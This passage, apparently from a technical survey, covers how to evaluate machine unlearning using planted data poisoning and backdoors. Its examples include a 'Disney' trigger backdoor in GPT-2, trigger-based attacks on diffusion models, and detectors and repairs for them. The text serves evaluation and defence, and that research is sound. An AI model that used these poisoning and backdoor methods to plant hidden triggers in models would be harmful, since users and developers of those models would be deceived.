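All these measures describe a model as it is now. Brief fine-tuning can restore knowledge that appears to be gone by these measures, because unlearning may only make an answer less likely while leaving most of the underlying information in the weights.

Training on the forget set teaches the answers again, so recovery alone does not prove that the unlearned model still had the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues therefore divided the retrained reference's improvement by the unlearned model's, again capping the ratio at 1. If further training raises the reference's score by 10 points and the unlearned model's by 20, the ratio is 0.5, meaning the unlearned model regained the material twice as fast as a model learning it for the first time.

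For models that each measure classed as unlearned, this ratio was 0.43 with the truth ratio, 0.48 with ROUGE and 0.68 with extraction strength. A ratio of 0.43 means the unlearned models improved about 2.3 times as much as the reference. With paraphrase probability the ratio was 0.98, so on that measure the unlearned models relearned hardly any faster than the reference. But paraphrase probability was also the least faithful of the 12 measures, and may be poor at detecting what survived unlearning.

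Quantisation provides cleaner evidence because it involves no training. If rounding a model's weights brings back a forgotten answer, the model must still have contained the information. Two of the membership-inference measures had the lowest score in that test, 0.48. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, by contrast, such measures were less robust to further training on the forgotten material than to quantisation. An evaluator who plans to release a model's weights should run both tests, and should give the retrained reference the same further training as the unlearned model.

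## Carrying poisoning tests from classifiers to generative models

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes two roles for backdoors in unlearning research. A developer may use unlearning to remove a backdoor that an attacker planted, and an evaluator may plant one to test whether an unlearning method works. The evaluator then knows exactly which examples the method should remove and which behaviour should disappear with them. Researchers developed most of these tests on image classifiers, and several parts of them depend on labels.

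### What classifier benchmarks hold fixed

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that small changes in a test could make the same attack look strong or useless. They reproduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 in roughly their original settings, where the attacks succeeded 69–92% of the time, and then changed one condition at a time. One attack, feature collision, alters training images so that the network represents them almost like a chosen target image. Its success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the training procedure also flipped and cropped images at random, as most modern training does. It fell to 7% when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for. A hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 18% on ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the original study's.

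The benchmark fixes the dataset, the number of poisons, the networks, the training recipe and how much an attacker may change each image. It chooses the target images with a fixed random seed, so every attack is tested on the same 100 cases. When a network trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may poison 500 of the 50,000 images. A "clean-label" backdoor, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, had succeeded 86% of the time with 500 poisons in its original setting. In the benchmark, which allows smaller changes to each image, it succeeded 1% of the time. An unlearning method tested on this version of the attack would have almost no backdoor behavior to remove.

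Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poison rate at 1% while varying the dataset's size, and saw no consistent trend in the attacks' success. Tests with the same percentage of poison are therefore not comparable if their datasets differ in size, which is another reason to report the number of poisons as well as their share.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach on a much larger scale, running 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence across 20 attacks, 32 defences, four networks, four datasets and five poison rates. It also sorted the attacks by whether they require control of the whole training run or only access to the data, and by whether the trigger is visible or invisible, covers a corner or the whole image, and is the same for every image or different for each. An evaluator of generative models should vary these properties too, because a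 method that removes one visible patch may fail on a trigger spread across the image.

### Translating the elements

Most of what an evaluator sets up before training a classifier has a direct equivalent for a generative model, but the outputs are harder to evaluate. If the planted behaviour is a fixed phrase, a program can search for it. If it is an insulting tone or a style of painting, the evaluator usually needs a judge model, a second model used to check each output for the behaviour.

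| Classifier test | Text generation | Image generation | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and training recipe | Documents, or prompts with answers | Images with captions | Yes |
| Poison rate | Share and number of poisoned texts | Share and number of poisoned pairs | Yes |
| Trigger | A word or phrase, or a patch on an input image | A word in the prompt or a pattern in the starting noise | Yes |
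| Target label | A fixed phrase, or a behaviour such as insults | A fixed picture, or a style or object | Yes for a fixed phrase or picture; otherwise it needs a judge model |
| Attack success rate | Share of sampled answers that show the behaviour | Share of sampled images that show it | As for the target label, with several samples per prompt |
| Clean accuracy | Task scores and comparisons of output distributions | FID, and how well images match their prompts | No direct counterpart |
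| True label of a triggered input | Answers to the same prompt without the trigger | Images from the same prompt and starting noise without the trigger | No counterpart; this comparison is a substitute |

A judge model makes mistakes, and these matter most when the planted behaviour is rare. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of the outputs that show the behaviour and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the unlearned model still shows the behaviour in 1% of its outputs, the measured rate is

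$$0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.02\approx2.9\%.$$

A model with no backdoor would still score 2%, so the evaluator should run the same judge on outputs from the clean-data model and check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand. Reporting 2.9% alone would make the backdoor look almost three times as common as it is.

### A four-step test

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned planted poisons into a general test of unlearning:

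1. Create the poisons and put them in the training data.
2. Train the model and measure the effect of the poisons.
3. Give the unlearning method every poison as its forget set.
4. Measure the effect again and compare it with that of a retrained reference.

The second step guards against testing removal on an attack that never worked. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used Witches' Brew against 100 randomly chosen test images, the attack failed on about 70% of them, so those images could not be used to test unlearning.

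The method receives every poison, so missed poisons can't explain a failure. Deleting only part of the manipulated data can even start an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues planted poisons together with "camouflage" examples that cancelled the poisons' effect, and the attack began to work when the developer retrained without the camouflage.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods, including clean fine-tuning, gradient ascent, SCRUB, SSD and NegGrad+, which is a form of gradient difference. A sixth method, noisy fine-tuning, adds random noise to each update of clean fine-tuning. The other two change only the last three layers of the network. Last-layer fine-tuning continues to train these layers on the retained data, while last-layer retraining resets them to random values before training them on that data. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the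 original training, which is generous for a large model.

The image model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned for 10 epochs on 25,000 film reviews from IMDb to recognise whether each review was positive or negative. In the main tests, about 1.5% of the training examples were poisons, or 750 images for CIFAR-10. There were four kinds of poison:

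- Targeted poisons make the classifier mislabel one chosen image. These came from Witches' Brew.
- Backdoor poisons make GPT-2 give the wrong sentiment for reviews that contain the word "Disney". The attacker put false labels on up to 355 training reviews with that word.
- Indiscriminate poisons lower the classifier's accuracy on all images.
- Gaussian poisons add random noise to training inputs. They have no noticeable effect on the model's accuracy, but they leave a trace that the evaluator can measure.

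### The Gaussian poison score

To make a Gaussian poison, the evaluator adds a noise vector $\xi$ to a training input $x$ of $d$ numbers, such as the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Each entry of $\xi$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon^2$. The model trains on $x+\xi$ with the original label, and the evaluator stores $\xi$.

After unlearning, the evaluator computes the gradient $g$ of the model's loss with respect to the input at the original $x$. This shows how the loss would change if each colour value changed slightly. The score is the normalised inner product

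$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}=\frac{\sum_j g_j\xi_j}{\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}.$$

For an input with two numbers, let $g=(3,4)$, $\xi=(0.2,0.6)$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The inner product is $0.6+2.4=3$, the length of $g$ is 5, and the score is $3/(0.5\times5)=1.2$.

If the model has no trace of the noise, $g$ does not depend on $\xi$, so the evaluator can treat $g$ as fixed. Each term $g_j\xi_j$ is then normal with mean 0 and variance $g_j^2\varepsilon^2$. Because the terms are independent, their variances add up to $\varepsilon^2\|g\|^2$. Dividing the sum by $\varepsilon\|g\|$ makes the variance 1, so the score follows the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$. This is true for any $g$, and therefore for any network, so the evaluator doesn't need to train a reference model to find the distribution of clean scores.

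If the model learned from the noise, the scores tend to shift away from zero. Training lowers the loss at $x+\xi$, so the loss at $x$ should fall slightly in the direction of $\xi$, which makes the inner product negative. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the shift as positive in their text, but in their plotted example the mean was −0.346 before noisy fine-tuning and −0.234 after. The sign doesn't matter as long as the evaluator looks for outliers on the correct side. The calculations below use the size of the shift.

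Suppose the mean has shifted by 0.3 and the variance is still 1. The evaluator wants to identify individual poisons while wrongly flagging only 1% of fresh noise vectors that the model never saw. The cut-off for $N(0,1)$ is 2.33, and the share of poisons beyond it is

$$1-\Phi(2.33-0.3)=1-\Phi(2.03)\approx2.1\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The test therefore finds only about one poison in 50.

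The average over all the poisons is much more informative. If the model retains no trace of the 750 poisons, the standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{750}\approx0.037$, so a mean of 0.3 is about eight standard errors from zero. An evaluator can then be almost certain that the model retains something of the group, but can't tell whether it retains anything of most individual images. At this strength the score is mainly useful for groups, although Pawelczyk and colleagues present it as a measure of what the model retains about individual examples.

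The Gaussian test needs only one poisoned training run. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that it took about half a minute for ResNet-18, compared with half an hour for targeted poisons and a week for indiscriminate ones. But the evaluator needs access to the model's gradients and has to add the noise before training. Noise can't be added directly to text, which consists of separate tokens, so for GPT-2 they added it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. An attacker who can only post text on a website couldn't poison a model this way.

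The derivation requires only that $g$ and $\xi$ be independent, so it also applies to generative models. For a diffusion model, the evaluator could use the gradient of the denoising loss with respect to the training image. This would avoid sampling and judge models, but it has not replaced them, because the score measures a trace of the training data and not what the model generates. The score is therefore better suited to checking the photographer's deletion request than to checking that a trigger no longer works. A mean near zero is weaker evidence of removal than a mean far from zero is of retention, since a model may retain information about an image that doesn't affect this gradient.

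### What the eight methods left behind

None of the methods removed every kind of poison. The results below are for Gaussian poisons in 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. A method that removed every trace of the poisons would still leave 1% of them flagged, which is the false positive rate.

| Method | Test accuracy | Poisons flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 90.2% | 2.8% |
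| Last-layer fine-tuning | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 87.3% | 1.5% |

The retrained reference had an accuracy of 89.9%. Clean fine-tuning matched that accuracy and would have passed a test of accuracy alone, but it left the trace of the poisons as strong as before. Noisy fine-tuning removed most of the trace and lost less than three points of accuracy.

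By contrast, most of the methods looked successful under standard membership inference, but this was no evidence that they worked, because the test had hardly done better than guessing at low false positive rates even before unlearning. The version in this study counts an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Pawelczyk and colleagues have shown that this simple test is inadequate, but not every form of membership inference is. Stronger versions, like the one in the NeurIPS competition, compare hundreds of models.

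Indiscriminate poisons gave almost the opposite ranking. With 750 poisons, the classifier's accuracy was 81.67%. Ten epochs of clean fine-tuning raised it to 87.71%, against 89.24% for retraining, recovering about four fifths of the lost accuracy. Last-layer fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 71.20%, last-layer retraining to 49.90%, and both gradient ascent and NegGrad+ to 10%, which is chance level.

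SCRUB made about half of the possible recovery in this test, reaching 85.48% accuracy. With 1,250 poisons, it raised accuracy from 69.62% to 84.15%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against indiscriminate poisons, which is too harsh given their own figures.

Accuracy is a poor way to confirm the removal of indiscriminate poisons, however, because it reflects both the attack's effect and the model's general quality. Extra training on clean data could raise accuracy without removing what the model learned from the poisons. The effect of targeted poisons can be measured separately from accuracy, and clean fine-tuning typically failed to remove it even though accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted poisons in ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

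### Label flips and visible patches

In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) had much better results with a cruder backdoor. They pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch onto 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of the total, and relabeled them as class zero. They then gave the complete list of poisoned images to more than 15 unlearning methods, most of which disabled the backdoor and kept the ResNet-18's accuracy high.

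Five methods failed. L-CODEC made the model assign nearly every input to class zero, so clean accuracy fell to 10% and the attack success rate was close to 100%. The other four came from the NeurIPS competition on face photographs, and one of them, FCS, kept the model accurate but left an attack success rate of 35%.

The retrained model had an attack success rate of about 10% even though its backdoor was gone, because one test image in ten belonged to class zero, the attack's target, and the model labelled those images correctly. In a classifier, leaving class-zero images out of the triggered test set avoids counting these correct labels as attack successes. A generator may also produce the planted behaviour without a backdoor, and the evaluator can only estimate how often by sampling from a clean model.

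Li, Thuraisingham and Wei also swapped labels between pairs of classes. With 2,500 false labels, methods such as PGU, which had removed the patch backdoor, restored accuracy but left the model predicting many of the false labels. SCRUB and FCS were among the most effective in this test. With 5,000, a method that pushes many weights towards zero achieved the best balance, though it had not been among the best with 2,500. FCS did well on both sets of swapped labels but not on the patch, so success against one kind of poison did not predict success against the other.

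These results don't contradict those of Pawelczyk and colleagues. A visible patch on a tenth of the images, always with the same false label, is probably one of the easiest manipulations to undo. One method that disabled it, a "second-order" update, barely changed the model when the task was to forget ordinary images. An unlearning method that passes this test may still fail on subtler poisons.

The same study adds to the doubts about membership inference. When Li, Thuraisingham and Wei retrained a model without 1,000 ordinary images of one class, five versions of the membership inference test classified between 6.6% and 100% of those images as unseen. After SSD, all five versions classified at least 89% as unseen, but SSD had damaged the model, which no longer labelled any of the removed images correctly, while the retrained model labelled 93.4% of them correctly.

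### From a label to generated text

For the Gaussian poisons, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave GPT-2 a classification head, a final layer that outputs one of the two sentiments. For the "Disney" backdoor, they kept GPT-2's ordinary output and trained the model to complete the sentence "The sentiment of the review is", so it had to generate the label as text from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Last-layer retraining and noisy fine-tuning both reduced the trace of the Gaussian poisons in the version with a classification head, but neither removed the backdoor from the version that generated text. This is the study's most important result for anyone applying classifier evidence to generative models, because both versions used the same network and film reviews.

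This comparison does not prove that generation caused the failure, because the two versions of GPT-2 differed in the kind of poison as well as in the output. A method that removes a trace of noise may not remove a backdoor. To separate the effects of poison and output, an evaluator would have to plant the same "Disney" backdoor in both versions. The successes with the classification head were also modest. At a false positive rate of 10%, the Gaussian test flagged only 11.9% of the poisons in GPT-2 before unlearning, so there was little to remove. The longest run of noisy fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 81.4%, compared with about 88% for retraining.

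For last-layer retraining, though, the output probably does matter. A new classification head only has to learn to choose between two labels, and 25,000 reviews are enough for that. Resetting the last three layers of a text generator destroys much of what it learned about writing during pre-training, and one epoch of film reviews can't restore it. In the generated-text test, the method left GPT-2 with 0% accuracy on ordinary reviews and a 100% poison success rate. A coin toss would score about 50% accuracy, so the model was evidently no longer producing the two labels properly. The 100% is therefore hard to interpret as evidence that a backdoor survived in an otherwise working model.

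Even this version of GPT-2 was far from open-ended generation. It produced one short answer that was either right or wrong, so the evaluator could still calculate accuracy and attack success as for a classifier. A model that writes a whole review could mention Disney in two samples but express the planted opinion in only one. The study did not test whether the eight methods would remove such a backdoor.

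### Why the poisons may be hard to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that poisons move a model's weights much further than ordinary examples do, so an unlearning method runs out of computation before it can move the weights back. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on fixed ResNet-18 features. Such a classifier has a single best set of weights, so the distance between two solutions doesn't depend on chance in training. Removing 384 poisons moved the solution much further than removing 384 random clean images.

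The results for indiscriminate poisons fit this explanation, since clean fine-tuning raised accuracy from 83.67% after two epochs to 87.71% after ten. Those for Gaussian poisons fit it less well, because more epochs of last-layer retraining did not reduce their trace. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to how differently two models behave. In one test by Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, models unlearned with SSD and PGU were equally far from the retrained model, but their accuracies were 82.4% and 91.5%.

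According to the second explanation, poisons move the weights in directions that clean examples can't correct. A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Let it predict $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let $x_2$ be a trigger that is zero in every clean example. The gradient of half the squared error on one example is

$$(w_1x_1+w_2x_2-y)\,(x_1,x_2).$$

Its second component is zero whenever $x_2=0$. If poisoned examples have pushed $w_2$ to 5, clean fine-tuning will leave it at 5, and the model will behave correctly until it receives an input with $x_2=1$.

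Pawelczyk and colleagues found nearly this situation in a linear regression with 1,000 inputs. The direction needed to undo 1,000 indiscriminate poisons was almost at right angles to the gradients from clean data. But they had built the dataset so that 950 of the inputs had a variance of only 0.0001, compared with 1 for the other 50. The poisons could therefore shift the model in many directions that clean data hardly affects. Gradient descent on this kind of problem corrects an error in such a direction roughly 10,000 times more slowly than in one of the 50 main directions.

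If deep networks behaved the same way, clean fine-tuning should have failed against indiscriminate poisons in ResNet-18, but it did best there. The explanation also implies an advantage for methods that train on the poisons themselves. Gradient ascent did reduce the effects of the targeted and Gaussian poisons in that network, but NegGrad+ never came close to removing them. Both explanations remain plausible for some attacks, but the linear experiments can't show how much either contributes in a deep network.

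The second explanation may apply more directly to language models. If the trigger is a token that never appears in the retained text, its input embedding gets no gradient during clean fine-tuning, at least in models that store input and output embeddings separately. Fine-tuning can then disable the backdoor only by changing how later layers respond to that embedding. An evaluator could test this by comparing a trigger made of common words with one made of a token absent from the clean text.

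### Letting users verify a deletion

In the tests so far, the evaluator controls the training. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes that ordinary users plant backdoors to check whether a company has honoured their deletion requests. Each user chooses a secret trigger and a random target label, then adds the trigger to some of their data and gives those examples the target label before uploading them. After asking for deletion, the user sends the model $n$ new inputs containing the trigger and counts how often it returns the target label.

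The decision is a hypothesis test. Let $q$ be the rate of target labels if the company deleted the data and $p$ the rate if it didn't. The user picks a threshold that keeps the risk of a false accusation low, and the test's power is the probability of catching a company that ignored the request. If $q$ is 10%, $p$ is 60% and the user sends 30 inputs, a user who makes an accusation after seeing ten or more target labels would wrongly accuse an honest company about 0.05% of the time and miss a dishonest one about 0.09% of the time.

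Sommer and colleagues tested image and text classifiers and kept both error rates below 0.1% with 30 queries when 5% of users took part and each marked half of their data. A company with a known backdoor defence could lower $p$, but usually not enough to escape detection.

The method has several requirements that limit its use:

- The user has to mark the data before training, which is too late for a photograph that is already in a dataset.
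- Each user needs enough data to plant a working backdoor.
- The company must not be able to tell who is sending the queries, or it could treat those inputs differently.
- The result applies only to the model that the user can query, not to other models or stored copies of the data.

Passing the test does not prove deletion, even when all of these conditions hold. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes a dishonest retraining strategy that passes because it avoids training directly on the marked examples.

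Detecting the planted data would be easier with generated text. A classifier with ten labels will often give the target label by chance, but a language model will almost never produce a secret string of random words that it hasn't learned. This puts $q$ close to zero, so a single appearance of the string would be strong evidence. Planting the string would be much harder, though, because about 250 documents reliably planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models, and few people contribute that many.

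## Checking backdoor removal in image generators

A backdoor in a classifier can only change the label, but one in an image generator might replace dogs with cats, put a logo in the corner or turn every picture black and white. A test designed for one of these behaviours may not detect the others, so the evaluator has to know what the planted behaviour looks like before measuring how often it still appears after removal.

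### Kinds of planted behaviour

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences for diffusion models. It groups the attacks by what the model draws when it receives the trigger, which may be text in the prompt or a pattern in the starting noise.

| Planted behaviour | Example | Basic success test | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed image | Every triggered input gives the same cartoon cat | Pixel difference from that image | How many individual images still match it |
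| Added patch | A small picture appears in the top-left corner | Pixel difference from the patch, or a judge model | The rest of the image |
| Added object | A prompt for a dog gives a dog and a zebra | Judge model: is there a zebra? | How often a clean model adds one |
| Swapped object | A prompt for a dog gives a cat | Judge model: is there a cat? | Whether the dog has come back |
| Changed style | Every triggered image is black and white | Judge model, or a classifier for that style | Whether the subject still matches the prompt |

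A fixed image is the easiest target to check, because a program can compare it with each generated image pixel by pixel. The usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixel values.

When a backdoor makes an image generator draw a cat instead of the requested dog, an evaluation needs to check for both animals. BackdoorDM uses a judge model to check whether a cat is present, and a separate score covers everything in the prompt except the dog. A picture with both animals therefore counts as a complete success for the attacker. After a repair, a picture with neither animal counts as a complete success for the defender, although the user asked for a dog.

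Some attacks target one particular person or thing. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) used a few photographs of one Chow Chow to make the phrase "beautiful car" produce that dog. A judge checking those pictures only has to look for a dog. If an attacker makes ordinary prompts about people produce one politician, the judge has to recognise the politician's face.

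To detect styles, researchers often train their own classifier. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, generated images from 10,000 captions with and without a request for a style such as Van Gogh's, then trained a classifier that told the two sets apart with over 98% accuracy. That is accurate enough to show that an attack works, but an error rate of even 1% or 2% matters when checking whether a repaired model still shows the style in 1% of its images.

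### How BackdoorDM scores an attack

For triggers in the prompt, the benchmark mainly uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 and has two models judge the pictures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, first answers one question about the target, such as whether the picture contains a cat. It then answers a yes-or-no question about each of the other things in the prompt, and the share of yes answers is the preservation score. For "a young man holding a cat on the street", these questions cover a man, a young man and a street, so a picture of an old man in a street scores two thirds. The other judge is a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier that gives each picture one label, and the attack counts as successful if that label is a kind of cat.

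The results below are for five attacks that replace dogs with cats. Rickrolling changes the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers for the diffusion model. EvilEdit directly edits a few of the diffusion model's weights, and BadT2I fine-tunes the model. The other two attacks misuse Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, methods for teaching a generator a new object from a few photographs.

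| Attack | Success, ViT | Success, GPT-4o | Preservation | Target CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% | 23.9 |
| Textual Inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% | 19.8 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 26.7 |
| DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 21.7 |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 24.9 |

Lin and colleagues take GPT-4o's higher figures as a sign that it uses more of each picture. They may be right, since the ViT detected a dog in only about half of the pictures for ordinary dog prompts. But some of the extra cats GPT-4o detected could be false positives, and there are no human labels to check them against.

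The gap between the judges also depends on the attack. If GPT-4o were always right and the ViT never reported a cat that wasn't there, the ViT would have missed 39% of the cats in EvilEdit's images but only about 1% of those in Rickrolling's. This is probably because Rickrolling replaces the whole prompt with "a photo of a cat", so the cat fills the picture, while EvilEdit keeps the rest of the scene. A judge's error rate on one attack may therefore not hold for another.

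The target CLIP score measures how closely the CLIP features of a triggered picture match those of a text describing the attacker's target. Textual Inversion has the lowest score of the five even though it draws a cat 89% of the time, while EvilEdit has the highest. The score probably reflects the rest of the scene as well as the cat, so a lower score after a repair could mean either that the cat is gone or that the whole picture is worse. The benign CLIP score compares ordinary pictures with their own prompts in the same way.

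To measure clean accuracy, GPT-4o answers yes-or-no questions about whether an image shows each thing in an ordinary prompt. The share of yes answers was 83–84% for four of the attacks and 71% for DreamBooth. The benchmark gives no figure for Stable Diffusion before the attacks, so it is unclear how much of the 16–17% shortfall for the first four is damage from the attacks and how much is the model's normal error.

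The benchmark also scores ordinary outputs with FID, which compares whole sets of pictures, and LPIPS, which compares pictures in pairs. For LPIPS, the evaluator gives the clean and backdoored models the same prompt and starting noise, and a vision network estimates how different the two pictures would look to a person. Textual Inversion barely changed ordinary pictures on this measure (0.006), while EvilEdit changed them much more (0.178) but had a slightly better FID (17.7 against 18.4). Reporting both measures is useful because a repaired model may produce different pictures that are just as good, which raises LPIPS without affecting FID.

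Evaluators can also use LPIPS to check whether a triggered prompt produces the picture it would produce without the trigger. They compare the repaired model's picture for the triggered prompt with a clean model's picture for the same prompt without the trigger, again starting from the same noise. Adding a word to the prompt changes the picture even in a clean model, so evaluators should first measure the size of that change.

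### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge finds the target in 5% of a repaired model's triggered pictures. On pictures that people have checked, it recognises 95% of those that show the target, which is its sensitivity $s$, and wrongly flags 3% of the others, which is its false positive rate $f$. If the true rate is $p$, the judge flags a share $q=sp+f(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.05-0.03}{0.95-0.03}\approx2.2\%.$$

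Well over half of the apparent successes are therefore the judge's mistakes.

A clean model sometimes draws the target too, for example when a caption about a dog also mentions a cat. Suppose the judge flags 4.4% of the pictures that a clean model draws from the same triggered prompts. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers this rate to 1.5%, so the backdoor accounts for about 0.65 percentage points of the repaired model's corrected rate of 2.2%. An error in the estimated false positive rate has little effect on this difference, as long as the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models' pictures. The judge's error rates may differ if the repair has left the pictures blurred or distorted.

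The correction adds its own uncertainty. If the 5% comes from 1,000 pictures and the judge's error rates are known exactly, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7% to 3.6%. If the evaluator estimated the false positive rate from only 200 pictures, the interval runs from below zero to about 5%. In that case, checking more of the judge's decisions by hand would narrow the interval more than generating more pictures would.

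### Detecting triggered inputs

Many defences leave the model unchanged and try to recognise inputs that contain a trigger. TERD, a 2024 method for triggers in the starting noise, reconstructs the trigger from the model and uses it to separate clean inputs from triggered ones. In the BackdoorDM benchmark, it classified all clean and triggered inputs correctly for three attacks. The triggers were conspicuous, a grey box or a picture of Hello Kitty, and each attack had a fixed target image. The benchmark has no TERD result for its fourth attack of this kind, which uses an invisible trigger. It also tests TERD only as a detector, so the perfect score is not evidence that the model can be repaired.

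How well a detector finds triggers in prompts depends heavily on the planted behaviour. Jiang and colleagues tested two detectors on 3,000 prompts, 60 of which contained a trigger. T2IShield flags prompts in which a trigger word dominates the model's attention, and UFID checks whether variations of a prompt all give similar pictures. The detectors were scored with F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the triggered prompts and raises few false alarms. One version of T2IShield scored 97.5% and UFID 87.2% when the backdoor made the model produce a fixed image, but the scores fell to 14.3% and 16.5% when it imposed a style, because most of the picture still followed the prompt.

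Two papers look for disturbances in the denoising process instead. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on clean prompts to predict how the generator's internal state changes from one step to the next. It flags a prompt when this prediction is too far off. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the generator's noise estimates at neighbouring steps and flags unusually large changes.

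Both papers also test newer generators. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the detector from Li and colleagues classified 96.8–99% of prompts correctly across five attacks. On Stable Diffusion v3.5, which uses a transformer instead of the older network design, they tested only the Rickrolling attack, and the detector classified 91.2% of prompts correctly. Wang and colleagues report an average of 86.1% on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 78.5% on the larger SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, another transformer model, the average was 81.1%, but they tested only two versions of BadT2I.

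Papers report very different results for older detectors. Li and colleagues found that the detector NaviT2I was right 94.8% of the time on the EvilEdit attack against Stable Diffusion v1.5, while Wang and colleagues found 66.1%. The two groups used different prompts and may have set up the attack differently. Published scores are a poor basis for choosing between detectors until somebody runs them all on the same attacked models.

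These accuracies also come from test sets with a far higher proportion of triggered prompts than a real service would receive. Li and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. If only one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a detector that classified 99% of both kinds correctly would raise about 100 false alarms for every trigger it found. And if the developer releases the weights, anyone can run the backdoored model without the detector.

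### Repairing the model

Removing a backdoor from an image generator may not be unlearning in the strict sense, because some backdoors have no forget set. EvilEdit inserts one in less than 20 seconds without any training examples, so the repaired model should be compared with the model before the edit. BiBadDiff is closer to ordinary data poisoning because it only mislabels part of the training data. But in BackdoorDM, it succeeded on only 34% of triggered prompts and left the model with a clean accuracy of 19%, so a removal test would start from a model that already performed poorly.

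#### Elijah and triggers in the noise

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, proposed the first method for both detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. It deals with triggers in the starting noise, and its first step is to reconstruct the trigger. For ordinary noise, the model's noise estimates average out to zero. A trigger shifts the noise, and for the backdoor to work, the model has to carry that shift through every denoising step. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that minimises

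$$\left\|\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[M(\epsilon+\tau,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\right\|,$$

where $\epsilon$ is ordinary starting noise, $M$ is the model's estimate at the first denoising step $T$, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how much of the shift should remain.

Elijah then adds $\tau$ to several samples of noise and generates an image from each. If the images are nearly identical and look like real pictures instead of noise, it classifies the model as backdoored. To repair the model, Elijah trains it so that its estimates for noise with $\tau$ match a frozen copy's estimates for the same noise without $\tau$. It also trains the model on clean images, which the model can generate itself.

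An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models of three types. They report detection accuracy close to 100% and almost no remaining backdoor effect. But all the attacks put the trigger in the noise and had a fixed target image. Elijah's detection step relies on the generated images being alike, so it would probably miss a backdoor that changed only the style. The repair also depends on $\tau$ being close to the real trigger.

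BackdoorDM's independent test on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave much less favourable results. A higher MSE means triggered images are further from the attacker's target, so a successful repair should raise it.

| Attack | MSE before → after Elijah | FID before → after Elijah |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 → 0.36 | 18.2 → 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 → 0.16 | 13.5 → 15.0 |
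| TrojDiff | 0.07 → 0.11 | 19.7 → 31.4 |
| InviBackdoor (invisible trigger) | 0.095 → 0.095 | 58.2 → 18.9 |

For InviBackdoor, Elijah greatly improved the quality of ordinary images but had no effect on the backdoor. An evaluator who looked only at FID would have rated this the best of the four repairs.

The average MSE is also hard to interpret without a clean model's MSE for comparison. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion have the same target image. If unrelated images have an MSE of about 0.36, VillanDiffusion's 0.16 could mean that all the triggered images still resemble the target somewhat, or that more than half still match it exactly and the rest don't resemble it at all. To show developers which is true, the evaluator should also report the share of images within a fixed distance of the target.

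#### Triggers in the prompt

T2IShield can also repair a model by locating the trigger text and editing the model to treat it as an empty string. In BackdoorDM, this cut the success rate of all five dog-to-cat attacks to zero, but the preservation score and clean accuracy also fell to zero every time. The repaired models no longer drew anything that the prompts asked for. Because this happened with all five attacks, the cause may be a fault in the benchmark's version of T2IShield, so the result is weak evidence against the method. It does show that a success rate of zero isn't enough to establish that a repair worked without the other scores.

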